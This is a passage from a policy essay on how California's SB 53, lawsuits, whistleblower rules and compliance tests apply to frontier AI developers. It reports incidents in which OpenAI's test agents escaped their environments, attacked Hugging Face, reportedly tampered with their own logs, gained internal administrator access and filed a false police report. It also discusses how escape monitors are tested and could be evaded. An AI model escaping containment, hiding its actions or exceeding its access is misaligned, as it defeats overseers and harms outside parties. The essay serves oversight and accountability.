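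The definition also requires a developer to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it knows whether it must report anything. These are some of the main questions that a report and a later investigation should answer. The developer makes the first judgement itself, and it will often prefer to conclude that it has nothing to report.

The confidential summaries that large developers send the state about risks from internal use might fill part of the gap. But Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to do fewer or less rigorous risk assessments if a reporting duty depends on those assessments and the law sets no minimum for them.

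The EU's Code of Practice is broader. It covers serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories are expected to report within five days. It would probably cover an attack like this one, although the Commission could not yet enforce its rules in July. Arnold and Llerena add that the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement. With such an agreement, American officials could learn about an accident at an American company from the Commission.

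### From subpoenas to a lawsuit

State attorneys general were able to question OpenAI without an incident report. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The attorneys general told the company to preserve its records on the unreleased model and on how the company discovered the incident (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena the same month (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

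California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. The same day, he called scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority for our office" (Cheng, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*).

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, was also investigating. On 2 October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* described the commission's inquiry as likely to escalate. Later that month, the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

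On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had got out. He also alleges that the company broke its internal policies.

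OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The two counts may not be comparable, since a brief escape onto another of OpenAI's computers and an attack on a stranger's database could each count as one incident. If they are comparable, OpenAI kept about two-thirds of the incidents private until a government demanded information.

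Bonta says that OpenAI has refused to give details of every incident it knows about, and has mostly sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages addressed to outsiders. OpenAI denies being secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

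The Unfair Competition Law has much smaller fines than SB 53, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but how a court counts violations may matter far more than that amount. The state is suing two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If the judge instead counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

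Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, which may be one reason he turned to the older laws. Those laws also don't require him to show that anything catastrophic was likely.

SB 53 could still matter in such a case because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" practices as well as deceptive ones, so a breach of another statute can support a claim. A developer that violated the framework it must have by law might in principle face both a fine under SB 53 and a court order under the Unfair Competition Law.

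Campaign groups are using the Unfair Competition Law too. In November, four organisations including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library, access to an Australian government health database and a false report to Philadelphia's police. It also uses the companies' own statements against them, including a warning in Anthropic's amended share filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

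The groups could make this argument because Anthropic had published the warning. Companies that watch such lawsuits may become more candid to avoid accusations of deception, or they may write less down. Accounting research by Rice, Weber and Wu gives some reason to fear that they will write less down.

California does not appear to have announced any fine or settlement under SB 53 by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of how well companies are complying, because the act has been in force for less than a year and a serious investigation can easily take longer. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

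### Proposals to widen SB 53

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. OpenAI made its own request to California on 21 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted developers to watch for models that could get past another organisation's defences and expose its private data.

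This wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face without requiring proof of deception or injury. It would probably not cover the false report to Philadelphia's police, because the agent did not need to break through any security. It also leaves out attacks on the developer. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents once gained administrator access to critical systems inside the company, which might be a better warning of a future catastrophe than the theft of test answers. OpenAI did separately ask for stronger protections against models that get around internal controls.

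Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, welcomed the request. He said the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, so it helps to hear it from OpenAI. But OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act. In November, the governor was still promising next steps.

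Arnold and Llerena want a much wider duty, under which companies would report surprising events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security, all before anyone gets hurt. Most of these reports could be brief and periodic, so that staff could deal with an emergency before writing about it. State agencies could set the details by regulation and would have investigative powers to ask for more. At present, a company has to supply little more than the date and a short summary, so officials would not learn how strong the test environment was, how long the company took to notice the escape or whether it had missed earlier warnings.

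A wider duty could backfire if companies respond by monitoring less. Suppose one developer finds 80 escapes because it watches its agents closely, and another finds five because it hardly looks. A law that punishes companies by the number of incidents would punish the careful developer more. For this reason, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could submit combined and anonymous reports. Such reports would protect careful and careless companies alike from embarrassment, but customers could not tell the two apart.

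A report's usefulness also depends on who reads it. Arnold and Llerena criticise restrictions in some state laws on sharing companies' assessments of their internal use of AI models. A report about a model that could threaten national security does little good if it stays in a state office that lacks the staff to understand it.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about an escaped agent or a skipped test long before any official does. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report that the company has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company.

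Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give anyone who files a report a monthly update on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. This could help avoid what happened at Blue Bell, where managers did not pass the laboratory's bad results up the company.

The protections apply only to "covered" employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the computers and notices agents using them strangely may not, even though that engineer could be the first to see an agent escape.

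An engineer outside the safety team would have some protection for reporting that a large developer broke its own framework. SB 53 makes that illegal, and another California law protects employees in general if they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. The engineer would have much less protection for warning the state about work that is dangerous but legal, such as a risky experiment that the framework permits.

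This gives companies with vague frameworks another advantage. The fewer specific promises a company makes, the fewer breaches its other employees can safely report.

There is some evidence that internal reporting helps companies. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found that American companies with more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits, so a large number of reports isn't necessarily a sign of misconduct. Managers can fix a problem cheaply if they hear about it early, and employees who trust the internal system may feel less need to go to a lawyer.

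Good management may also explain the link, since employees are more likely to speak up at a well-run company, and such a company may face fewer lawsuits even if nobody uses its hotline. Lawsuits are an imperfect measure of harm to the public, especially for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat a lack of reports as reassuring. If one AI developer receives 40 internal safety reports in a year and a similar one receives none, employees at the second may be afraid to report or may not expect anyone to listen.

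### How much did SB 53 contribute?

SB 53 arguably failed its first serious test in 2026. Models escaped, attacked another company and apparently tampered with their own logs, but the emergency office did not think the act required the incident to be reported. Mission Local found that the act did not cover later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta either. Scott Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong, but later told Mission Local that his original bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits.

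A more favourable reading is that published duties gave investigators and the public a standard to hold companies to. Bonta's lawsuit relies heavily on the difference between what OpenAI promised and what it allegedly did. Watchdogs had already used the company's frameworks this way in disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and later models.

The first reading has better support on incident reporting. Almost everything the public knows about the attack came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, investigators whom OpenAI let in, or a subpoena, all of which would have existed without SB 53. Many of OpenAI's promises would also have existed without it, since the company was publishing safety commitments years before the law, and Bonta is relying on older statutes to enforce them.

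The second reading could become more convincing if a court uses a company's legally required framework against it. Suppose OpenAI had promised in its framework to check every day whether agents had left their test environment. Bonta could then prove a breach by showing that staff had skipped the check. Without a promise that specific, he has to persuade a judge that OpenAI misled people or that the way it tests its models is a public nuisance.

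## How to tell substance from paperwork

Companies under investigation often cite their compliance programs when asking for leniency, so American prosecutors have had a lot of practice spotting programs that exist only on paper. The questions they ask also apply fairly well to AI safety frameworks.

### What prosecutors ask

The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives prosecutors three main questions about a company's compliance program: is it well designed, does it have enough resources and authority to function, and does it work in practice? Prosecutors consider the program as it was at the time of the offense and as it is when they decide whether to bring charges, so a company can earn credit for improvements it made in between.

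The September 2024 edition of the Department of Justice's corporate compliance guidance seems to be the latest. It added AI to the risks that prosecutors assess, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*. On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced separate guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the department now calls "Super Intelligence".

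*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies should be ready to tell prosecutors what their AI is authorised to do, how they track its risks, and how managers learn of incidents. Instructing an AI system to "follow the law" is not enough by itself. But a compliance program can earn credit even if it fails to prevent misconduct, especially if it catches the problem early. The guidance creates no new legal duties, and breaking a safety framework, for example by skipping a promised test, is not in itself a federal crime.

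In 2008, the department told prosecutors to check whether a company had merely a "paper program" or one it had designed, implemented, reviewed and revised effectively. *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (Chen and Soltes, 2018) recounts that prosecutors repeatedly criticised the "paper program" of the German engineering company Siemens that year. Siemens paid the US authorities a record $800 million.

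A well-written document can be strong evidence that a program is well designed, but it is much weaker evidence that the program works in practice.

### Counting the wrong things

The department's guide grew out of questions that Hui Chen drafted as its first compliance consultant. Chen found that companies routinely brought prosecutors large binders of policies and counted their financial controls, but had no evidence that they had tested them and did not track how often staff broke the rules. Some reported how many times they had trained the wrongdoers on the subject of their misconduct.

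Morgan Stanley gave its employee Garth Peterson seven training sessions and 35 reminders about the kind of bribery that prosecutors later accused him of. They charged him but not the bank. Peterson said that people could join a training call, give their name and put the phone aside. He had an obvious reason to blame the training, but the number of sessions doesn't prove him wrong.

Chen and Soltes explain why training completion rates and disciplinary records mislead. Many companies consider their training effective if 90% or 95% of employees finish it, but finishing doesn't show that anyone learned anything. Others list the employees they have disciplined, but punishing five people is much less impressive if 50 broke the rules than if only five did.

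If an AI developer reports that it ran 200 safety tests, readers still don't know whether the tests could have detected a dangerous ability or whether anyone would have acted on a bad result. Similarly, a report of three delayed releases is hard to interpret unless readers know how many models crossed a threshold.

Companies often don't know whether their own compliance programs work. Chen and Soltes cite a survey in which 70% of companies tried to measure effectiveness, but only a third of those, fewer than a quarter of all the companies, were confident in their measures. Langevoort quotes a compliance officer who admitted "We haven't figured that out yet" when asked whether the company's program was effective.

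Better questions are not enough on their own. When the department published Chen's list in 2017, companies began to use it as a manual and picked data that made their programs look good. This is likely to happen with any published tests, so the best ones require evidence that is hard to fake.

### What a clean record is worth

A developer might answer that none of its models has ever caused a catastrophe. This is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that each release has the same independent chance p of causing one. The chance that n releases cause none is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

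(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 30 clean releases, the bound is still about 10% per release. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean releases, far more than any developer will make in the near future.

The record can't rule out a 10% risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is that high. It is also weak evidence of whether a developer is careful or careless. A developer whose releases each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe has a 74% chance of getting through 30 releases without one. If the risk is 0.1%, the chance is 97%. For someone who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely, the clean record should raise the probability that the developer is the safer kind to only 57%.

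The calculation also favors the developer. New models are usually more capable than old ones, so 30 releases of weaker models are poor evidence about the next release. Some harm could also come long after a release.

Most of the evidence therefore has to come from things that happen more often than catastrophes, such as near misses and routine testing and monitoring. The same formula is much more useful here because trials are easy to run. Chen and Soltes suggest using "mystery testers" to check whether a company's whistleblower hotline works. An AI developer could similarly let an outsider plant 300 fake escape attempts for its monitors to find. If the monitors caught all 300, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate would be about 1%.

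The outsider would also know how many attempts there were, whereas a count of real near misses depends partly on how hard the company looks for them. But the 1% applies only to attempts like the planted ones, and a capable model that is trying to hide may behave quite differently.

### Seven tests for a safety framework

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* criticizes SB 53 for providing only "disclosure of intentions" and not verified compliance. The tests below can indicate whether a company acts on its stated intentions.

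| Test | What to look for | Who can see it | How a company could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises exact enough to break | A number, a deadline or a specific action | Anyone who reads the framework | Make exact promises about trivial things |
| Decisions that cost the company something | A release that it delayed, restricted or cancelled because of a finding | Staff and directors; the public only if the company discloses it | Present an ordinary delay as a safety decision |
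| A named person able to stop a release | A job title, a clear power to refuse, and examples of its use | Anyone can see the title, but staff know whether the power is real | Appoint someone whom the chief executive can easily overrule |
| Disclosed deviations | Published accounts of promises the company failed to keep | Auditors can look for lapses that the company left out | Admit small lapses and omit serious ones |
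| Reasons for every revision | Marked-up text with a reason for each material change | Anyone who has both versions | Call a weaker promise a clarification |
| Staff and budget | People, computing power and time, compared with the work promised | Managers, directors and auditors | Relabel existing staff as safety staff |
| Checks by outsiders on samples they choose | An outsider who picks the models, dates and records to examine | The outsider; the public if the report has few redactions | Offer a choice among samples prepared in advance |

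Outsiders can judge how exact a company's promises are and its reasons for revisions by reading, but skilled writing can satisfy both tests. Costly decisions are much better evidence, because a company that cared only about appearances would have little reason to give up weeks of sales. The prosecutors' guide includes a similar question about deals that a company stopped, changed or examined more closely because of compliance concerns.

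It is harder to judge a developer that has never made a safety decision that hurt its business, because a developer whose models are all harmless has no reason to delay a launch. The record becomes suspicious when models keep crossing the framework's thresholds and no launch is ever delayed.

The power to stop a release needs a similar test. A safety chief who has never refused anything may have seen only safe models, or may have learned that refusing is pointless. Chen's questions for prosecutors include the turnover of compliance staff, which could help tell these cases apart. If three people have left the job in two years, outsiders should ask why.

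Disclosed deviations count in a company's favour, up to a point. Suppose a framework contains 50 promises, and the company has a 99% chance of keeping each one in any quarter. If deviations are independent, the company has only about a 13% chance of getting through a year without one. So a developer with a detailed framework that reports no deviations for several years probably isn't looking for them or isn't reporting them.

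SB 53 discourages this kind of honesty, because a developer that admits breaking its framework gives the Attorney General evidence for a fine. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) notes that under the EU's Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A similar rule for small, promptly reported deviations would make disclosure less risky, though a company could abuse it by reporting lapses instead of preventing them.

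Staff numbers are useful only when compared with the workload. A team of five has about 1,100 working days in a year. If each release needs 100 of those days for testing, the team can test eleven releases a year and could not meet a framework's commitment to test twenty.

Outside checks work best when the company can't predict what the outsider will examine. The repeat measurements in Gujarat worked in a similar way. At an AI developer, the outsider could choose a release date at random and ask for every test result and approval from the two weeks before it.

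A company could pass all seven tests and still have a poor framework, for instance one that carefully guards against the wrong danger. But if it fails most of them, outsiders have little reason to believe that the framework affects what the company does.

### Making a vague promise checkable

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains a vaguely worded promise that leaves a lot open. If a model reaches one of the framework's danger levels, Google will release it "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". Residual risk is the risk that remains after Google applies its safeguards.

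Google doesn't specify who makes this decision or how much risk is acceptable. It lists the kinds of evidence the decision could take into account but sets no minimum. It would clearly break the promise only by releasing a model without any decision at all. A checkable version for models that are dangerous in cybersecurity might read:

> Before release, an outside team will spend at least 200 hours attacking the safeguards. If it finds a universal jailbreak, Google will not release the model until it has fixed the flaw and the team has spent another 200 hours without finding one. The head of frontier safety must approve the release in writing, and only the board can overrule a refusal. Google will publish the team's findings within 30 days of release. If Google makes an exception to any of these rules, it will publish the exception and the reason within 14 days.

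An inspector could check this promise with time sheets, the team's report, a signature and a few dates. The public could check whether Google published the findings on time.

The number of hours is only an illustration, and a good one would be hard to choose, because ten hours were enough to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.3-Codex, while 3,000 were not enough for an early version of Anthropic's classifiers. Google could also hire a weak team, so a stronger version would let someone else choose the team.

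Google might object that a fixed rule would sometimes waste its time, for example when a similar model is already freely available. In such cases, it could make an exception and explain why. Google would keep almost as much freedom as before, but outsiders would know when it had departed from its normal procedure. Even so, Google probably won't commit to such a rule unless the law requires it or competitors do the same.

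### Google DeepMind's framework under the tests

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, published on 17 April 2026, appears to be current. It introduced "tracked capability levels", a lower set of danger levels meant to identify significant risks before they become severe. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still uses them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate legal frameworks, but Google does not seem to have done so. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI, tentatively welcomes this. California can presumably enforce the document that Google presents as its main safety policy, so the wording matters more than it would in a voluntary policy.

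| Test | Result | What outsiders cannot determine |
|---|---|---|
| Exact promises | Partly passes | Where Google draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk |
| Costly decisions | Unclear | Whether a test result delayed a release that Google would otherwise have made |
| Named person able to stop a release | Fails | Who can refuse, and who can overrule them |
| Disclosed deviations | Fails | What Google found when it reviewed its own adherence |
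| Reasons for revisions | Mostly fails | Why Google narrowed its rule on retesting models |
| Staff and budget | Fails | Whether the testers have enough people and time |
| Outside checks | Partly passes | Whether outsiders will be able to choose what they examine |

Google's most specific promise is to assess a new frontier model's dangerous abilities before first releasing it outside the company. A footnote lets the same unnamed "governance function" approve exceptions for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

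The promise is weaker for updated models. Google will consider a further assessment if an update brings meaningful new abilities or a material improvement in performance, and Google also believes this could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. The rule behind February's dispute over Deep Think, as Gallagher quoted it, had only the first condition. Under the new wording, Google could accept that an update had made a model far more capable and still skip the full assessment because it believed the risk was acceptable, even though the assessment is supposed to help Google check that belief.

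The change has a practical justification, since Google produces many versions of each model and can't fully assess every one. It checks new versions for large changes and may run lighter tests of dangerous abilities. But outsiders can't tell how often those lighter checks replaced a full assessment that the old rule would have required.

Google recommends a security level for each of its main danger levels, but it can accept a lower one if its protection matches what other companies give similar models. When deciding whether to release a model, it can also consider whether equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards are already available. This is reasonable for one company, since a safeguard does little good if an attacker can use another model. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could justify weak safeguards by pointing to the others.

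Some danger levels are defined more precisely than others. One level for automated research is reached when a model can fully replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at roughly the same cost. The level for stealth is reached when Google "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control. The GovAI commentary calls this definition notably vague, although it may be the most important of the new levels to get right.

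The governance section is three sentences long. Google states there that it has clearly defined responsibilities and procedures for escalating problems, but names no person or committee. The commentary's objection is that readers can't learn who may block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Google DeepMind promises to review its adherence to the framework at least once a year, which is more than a program that existed only on paper would need. But the review goes to unnamed "corporate governance bodies", and Google doesn't commit to publishing it. Without publication, readers can't tell whether the review found any broken promises.

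Google's version history lists six changes in version 3.1 but gives a purpose for only one, the stronger security standard. Zhu counted six weakened commitments in the same revision, none of which the history describes as weaker. The narrower rule on retesting presumably falls under "more detail on our risk management process". According to the commentary, version 3.1 was the only version without a press release, though Google marked its announcement of the previous version (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) as updated the same day. In Google's favour, the history links to every earlier version, so readers can find the changes by comparing the texts.

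Google seems to do more outside checking than it promises. Its framework commits it only to involve external experts "as needed", but the Gemini 4 Argon report has sections on independent external testing for all three kinds of misuse that the framework covers: weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Judging Google by its framework alone would underrate its outside checks. Still, customers can't count on this testing, because Google could drop it for its next model without clearly breaking the framework.

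Public evidence is not enough to tell whether Google's framework is only paperwork. The framework fails several tests because Google has not published the relevant information, and a careful company whose lawyers kept that information private would fail them too.

### Who could find out the rest

Much of the missing information must exist inside Google. Jonas Schuett proposed one way to examine such records in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Internal auditors work for the company but are independent of its senior managers and report directly to the board. They check whether the company's risk management works rather than running the safety tests themselves.

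At Google, internal auditors could find out who approved each release, what evidence that person had, and whether anyone had objected. They could see confidential material without sending it outside the company. Schuett adds that auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact for whistleblowers. SaferAI's scores suggest that many developers have not yet described internal audits, even though these are a fairly ordinary check.

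Internal auditors still depend on the company for their pay and careers, and the public doesn't normally see their reports. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examine having an independent reviewer assess whether a developer is following its own framework. They describe versions from minimal to comprehensive, which differ in what the reviewer may see and how much the company discloses afterwards. They also warn that reviews can create security risks, cost money and damage a company's reputation.

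A reviewer at Google could start with the rule on retesting. Google would list every model version it had released, and the reviewer would choose ten at random and ask why staff had or hadn't done a full assessment of each. If staff had wrongly skipped the assessment for 20% of versions, a sample of ten from a long list would have only about an 11% chance of missing every case. The reviewer would also need to check that the list was complete, such as by comparing it with Google's public release notes.

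The two kinds of review could support each other. If internal auditors examined every release and an outsider repeated a random sample of their work, the outsider would need much less time and access than for a full review. The internal auditors would also have a reason to be careful, because they wouldn't know which of their findings the outsider would check.

Google could answer some of the open questions without hiring anyone. It has already promised to assess its own adherence every year, so it could publish the results, with redactions where necessary.
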